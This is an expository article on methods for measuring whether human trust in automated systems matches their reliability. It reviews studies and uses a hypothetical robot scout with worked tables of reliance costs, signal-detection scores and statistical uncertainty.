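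Each score also describes only one moment. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, a 2024 article, defines calibration as the accuracy of a trust judgment at a given point as trust develops. A teammate's trust could be well calibrated in the morning and 20 points too low after the teammate sees the scout fall into a ditch.

### When trust stays on its own scale

Many researchers keep the questionnaire and test only whether people trust a more reliable machine more. This was the most common method in the papers Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed. If the scout's average rating is 6.1 on roads and 5.2 in grass, and the difference is statistically significant, a researcher using this method would call trust calibrated.

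Wischnewski and colleagues object that this shows only that people can tell the two cases apart. The 5.2 might still be far too high for a robot that is wrong 40% of the time, and the 6.1 might be too low for one that is right 95% of the time. They advise researchers to avoid such relative measures.

That is good advice for diagnosing overtrust, but relative measures can show whether trust depends on reliability, which a simple gap can't. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts every machine at 60% will match the scout's reliability in grass by luck. Researchers can discover this only by changing the reliability and seeing whether trust changes with it.

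Yu and colleagues (2019) compared trust with reliability using a simple decision support system. People began with different levels of trust, but over repeated interactions their trust approached the system's accuracy. It rose when the system was more than 70% accurate and fell when it was less accurate. This is encouraging evidence that people can learn a system's accuracy from experience, provided it stays the same for long enough. But the scout may leave the grass before its teammate has seen more than one or two labels there.

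Other researchers calculate a correlation between trust and reliability, which Wischnewski and colleagues consider an improvement. A correlation has no units, so it works with a 7-point scale, but it discards the size of the change. Suppose the scout is also 80% reliable on gravel, and two teammates give these ratings:

| | Reliability | Teammate A | Teammate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 95% | 6.5 | 5.7 |
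| Gravel | 80% | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Tall grass | 60% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Correlation with reliability | | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both correlations are perfect, but A's trust changes five times as much as B's. With only two contexts, the correlation would be even less informative, because any two different ratings give either +1 or −1. The correlation is undefined for the teammate whose trust is the same in every context.

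In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) used a related measure called trust sensitivity, which is how much a person's trust changes as the automation's reliability changes. They pointed out that someone with very high sensitivity may be overreacting. A slope above 1 indicates overreaction when trust is rated as a percentage, but the correct slope for a questionnaire scale is unknown.

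### Judging reliance instead

Another way to avoid the units problem is to measure whether people relied on the machine when they should have, instead of measuring their trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* notes that calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way, often by changing a system's trustworthiness and recording how much people rely on it.

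Wischnewski and colleagues found 18 papers with a behavioural measure of this kind. In one, by Jensen and colleagues, people searched images for dangerous vehicles and could hand some images to an automated aid. The researchers used the aid's reliability and the points offered for speed and accuracy to calculate the ideal number of images to hand over. In one condition, handing over 18 images would count as overtrust and handing over 10 as undertrust.

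The method requires a person who can choose, case by case, whether to accept the machine's output. A teammate can accept or check each of the scout's labels, but a soldier riding in a driverless truck mostly has to accept the whole system. Wischnewski and colleagues suggest that researchers could at most observe when such a person takes over.

For decisions that people make case by case, researchers can use Chen and colleagues' table of misuse and disuse. The table draws on signal detection theory, which describes how well people distinguish a signal (here, a correct output from the machine) from noise.

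| The robot's label | What the teammate does | Outcome | Signal detection term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use | Hit |
| Right | Overrides it | Disuse | Miss |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse | False alarm |
| Wrong | Overrides it and corrects it | Proper disuse | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Overrides it but makes another mistake | Error | Error |

The last row matters because a teammate can correctly reject a wrong label and still choose an alternative that is no better. For example, the robot scout might label a flooded path passable, and the teammate might rightly doubt it but send the patrol through a minefield instead.

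Proper use and proper disuse are the appropriate decisions, so counting them seems natural. Suppose one teammate accepts every label over 100 crossings, while another accepts labels on roads and checks every label in grass. In this example, checks catch every failure and count as overrides.

| | Accepts everything | Checks only in grass |
|---|---|---|
| Proper use | 88 | 76 |
| Disuse | 0 | 12 |
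| Misuse | 12 | 4 |
| Proper disuse | 0 | 8 |
| Appropriate decisions | 88 | 84 |
| Cost of checks, at 1 each | 0 | 20 |
| Cost of unnoticed failures, at 5 each | 60 | 20 |
| Total cost | 60 | 40 |

The teammate who accepts everything makes more appropriate decisions, but the patrol's total loss is 50% higher. Counting appropriate decisions is misleading because it weights an unnecessary check and an unnoticed failure equally, although the failure causes five times the loss. If an unnoticed failure caused less than 2.5 times the loss of a check, accepting everything would lead to a smaller total loss.

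The table also classifies each decision using information that the teammate didn't have at the time. In grass, 12 of the 20 checks count as disuse because the label turned out to be right, even though checking was sensible every time.

Signal detection theory offers a partial remedy. The teammate who checks only in grass accepts 76 of the 88 right labels (86%) and 4 of the 12 wrong ones (33%). The sensitivity index d′ combines these shares:

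d′ = z(0.86) − z(0.33) ≈ 1.5

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The teammate who accepts everything accepts 100% of both right and wrong labels, so their decisions show no ability to tell them apart. Sensitivity therefore ranks these two teammates correctly. But someone who checks every label also shows no such ability, and their total cost would be 100, so researchers still have to report the costs.

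A single score can also combine two habits. Chen and colleagues draw on work by Meyer and colleagues that distinguishes acting on an alert from taking no precautions when there isn't one. A person who has seen many false alarms may ignore "blocked" labels but accept every "passable" one. Researchers can detect this pattern by scoring responses to the two kinds of label separately.

None of these scores measures trust, because people also rely on machines for reasons other than trust, such as workload. The aviators' use of automation showed this, and Wischnewski and colleagues make the same criticism of behavioural measures.

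### Whether well-calibrated people perform better

Merritt and colleagues tested whether people perform better with a machine when their trust matches its reliability. Participants screened bags for dangerous objects with an automated aid. Over successive blocks, the aid's reliability rose from 80% to 95% in five-point steps for some people and fell from 95% to 80% for others. Calibration had only a minimal association with task performance and with detection of the aid's failures.

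One possible explanation is that the aid's reliability never changed enough to require different behaviour. With the scout's costs, relying on a label makes sense whenever it is more than 80% likely to be right. Someone who trusted the aid at 85% throughout would therefore make the same decisions as someone whose trust correctly rose from 80% to 95%. The costs in Merritt and colleagues' task may have differed, so this is only a guess.

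The scout's teammates show how weak the link can be. The table is based on the assumption that each of them checks labels wherever their trust is below 80%.

| Teammate | Absolute error | Slope | Checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts equally everywhere | 0.112 | 0 | Nowhere | 60 |
| Adjusts too little | 0.11 | 0.29 | In grass | 40 |
| Adjusts correctly but trusts too little | 0.20 | 1 | Everywhere | 100 |
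| Adjusts too much | 0.088 | 2 | In grass | 40 |
| Matches reliability | 0 | 1 | In grass | 40 |

Three teammates with very different calibration perform equally well because their trust is on the correct side of the threshold in both places. The first two have almost the same absolute error but different losses. In such a group, calibration could easily correlate weakly with performance, even though trust on the wrong side of the threshold causes the losses.

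Accurate trust still matters because when the stakes change, the threshold moves, and a human teammate whose trust was wrong but harmless may start making bad decisions. An experiment with a fixed scoring rule may never test this.

### What calibration studies have measured

Wischnewski and colleagues started from more than 1,000 papers and kept studies that assessed people's trust in some way, defined the system's ability, and matched the two, for example by testing whether people trusted a more reliable system more. An experiment that compared trust with and without an explanation didn't qualify unless it also accounted for how good the system was.

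Many health studies failed this test because they aimed to increase trust whatever the system's ability. Only two of the 96 papers concerned medicine.

The papers reported 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and no field studies. At least 29 of the laboratory studies recruited students, while only eight recruited experts. The lack of field studies is a serious gap for research on robots in patrols, because laboratory participants rarely face physical danger and have little time to build a history with the machine.

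The survey also found that few studies measured what a system could do. In most, researchers set the system's reliability themselves, as in Merritt and colleagues' experiment. This makes trust easier to score but leaves out the uncertainty about reliability that people on a real patrol would have.

The results were mixed, even on this generous definition of calibration. People generally distinguished reliable systems from unreliable ones, but in some studies they trusted unreliable systems too much and reliable ones too little, so their slope, in terms of the scores above, was below 1. A system's history also affected how people judged it. In one experiment, they rated a system whose reliability had dropped from 100% to 80% as less reliable than one that had stayed at 80%.

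Another experiment in the survey bears on Lee and See's suggestion that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. Pop and colleagues varied whether a system's reliability rose from 60% to 80%, fell from 100% to 80% or stayed at 80%. Wischnewski and colleagues report that people who expected a lot from automation adjusted their trust more appropriately than others when reliability rose, but not when it fell, as a robot's might when a patrol enters tall grass.

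The survey is limited to publications in English, and one person screened most of the papers, although three people had first agreed well on a sample. It counts only performance as capability, not process or purpose. Its searches ended in November 2022, so its finding about field studies doesn't cover later work.

Some of the measurement problems have continued. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* finds that calibration and reliance were still measured in the same way in 2026, and Ventura and colleagues still find trust ratings without evidence of performance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a study of how people rely on AI advice, acknowledges that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of the system's performance. The researchers had not measured performance, so they asked people whether their own trust matched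 it. The teammate who trusts the scout at 88% everywhere would probably answer yes, because people don't knowingly hold the wrong level of trust.

*Trust in automated vehicles*, a 2023 article, argues that assessing the balance between trust and capability qualitatively reveals more about how, why and when people use automation than measuring it objectively does. For example, a driver who prepares to take over when they expect the car to ask for help could be well calibrated, while a driver who distrusts a car that drives safely and legally is not.

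Assessments like these can explain behaviour that a score can't. But the second example depends on knowing that the car drives safely, which is a claim about its reliability. A qualitative assessment also can't show whether a new display has reduced overtrust in grass from 28 points to 10.

### Trust, reliance and capability in one game

*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring trust, reliance and capability together on ratio scales, which have a true zero, so a score of 60 is twice as much as a score of 30. It describes a planned experiment and reports no results.

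In their online game, a person and a simulated robot called Otto sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt. The person first plays alone while the software adjusts the speed until they can sort 80% of the pieces. They then play three rounds with Otto, which can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of its pieces in time, with a different rate each round and the rates in random order. Otto never puts a piece in the wrong place, so all its failures come from being too slow.

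The person starts with all the work and can hand any share of it to Otto at any time. That share measures reliance. Every 20 pieces, the belt stops and the person rates their trust in Otto and in themselves. Goroza and colleagues plan to recruit about 100 people in the United States and to test whether personality and culture affect the results.

Asking about trust during each round and recording reliance continuously would clearly improve on a questionnaire at the end. Each person also experiences all three levels of capability, so researchers can calculate a slope for every individual.

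The harder problem is deciding what trust scores should match. Goroza and colleagues introduce a "Calibration Ratio" without giving a formula for it. If it divided trust by capability, 30% trust in a robot with 20% capability would give 1.5, while 90% trust in a robot with 80% capability would give about 1.13, even though trust is 10 percentage points too high in both cases. Such a ratio would make errors about poor robots look worse than errors of the same size about good ones.

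Matching reliance to capability could lower the team's score. Suppose a person can correctly sort any 80 of every 100 pieces but no more, and each correctly sorted piece earns a point. The person should give Otto only the other 20, however capable Otto is.

| Otto's capability | Points if Otto gets 20% of the work | Points if Otto's share equals its capability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84 | 84 |
| 50% | 90 | 75 |
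| 80% | 96 | 84 |

A player who always handed over 20% would earn the most points but appear not to respond to capability. Real players may also sort more accurately when they have fewer pieces, which would change the best share. The researchers could calculate the best share for each person and measure how far that person's reliance is from it.

### A minimum test for the scout

Suppose researchers want to know whether the scout's message about tall grass calibrates trust. At a minimum, the test would need these steps:

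1. Choose at least three contexts in which the scout's reliability differs, such as roads, gravel and tall grass. Relying should be the better choice in some of them and checking in others.
2. Measure the scout's reliability in each context, in trials where nobody intervenes.
3. Randomly assign people to a display with the message or the same display without it, and vary the order of the contexts.
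4. In each context, before people see the outcome, ask how many of the next 10 labels they expect to be right. Ask separately how much they trust the robot there.
5. Record whether they accept or check each label, whether it was right, and what the checks and failures cost.
6. Calculate each person's signed error, absolute error, slope and total cost, then compare the two groups.

The researchers should also decide before collecting data how large a gap counts as overtrust. Otherwise, they could choose a definition that makes the message look effective.

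Repeated questions could themselves draw attention to the terrain and improve calibration in both groups. The researchers could test this by having some people do the whole task without the questions and comparing their behavior with the others'.

The results should state the uncertainty in both trust and reliability. With 76 correct labels in 80 road trials and 12 in 20 grass trials, the true difference in reliability could plausibly be between about 16 and 57 points. If a teammate's trust falls by 35 points between roads and grass, the slope could be between 0.6 and 2.3, which is too wide a range to tell whether the teammate adjusted too little or too much. With 100 trials in each place and the same success rates, the range for the slope would narrow to about 0.8 to 1.5.

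Small samples also make people look less calibrated than they are. If the scout's true reliability in grass is 60%, its success rate over 20 trials will differ from 60% by about 9 points on average, so a teammate who trusts it at exactly 60% will seem to be off by that much.

Measuring trust adds uncertainty to the comparison. If 30 people report their trust in the robot on grass and their answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for their average is about 6 points. Reliability measured over 100 trials has a margin of nearly 10 points, so the margin for the gap between trust and reliability is about 11 points. The test could clearly detect average overtrust of 28 points, but not of 10.

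Measuring both trust and behaviour also helps researchers find where a message fails. If people who see the message expect 6 in 10 labels to be right but check no more often than people who don't see it, the message has corrected their expectations, and researchers should look for another reason they don't check, such as time pressure. If people check more often but still expect 9 in 10 labels to be right, they may be treating the message as an order. They would then have no reason to check when the scout enters a marsh and displays no message.
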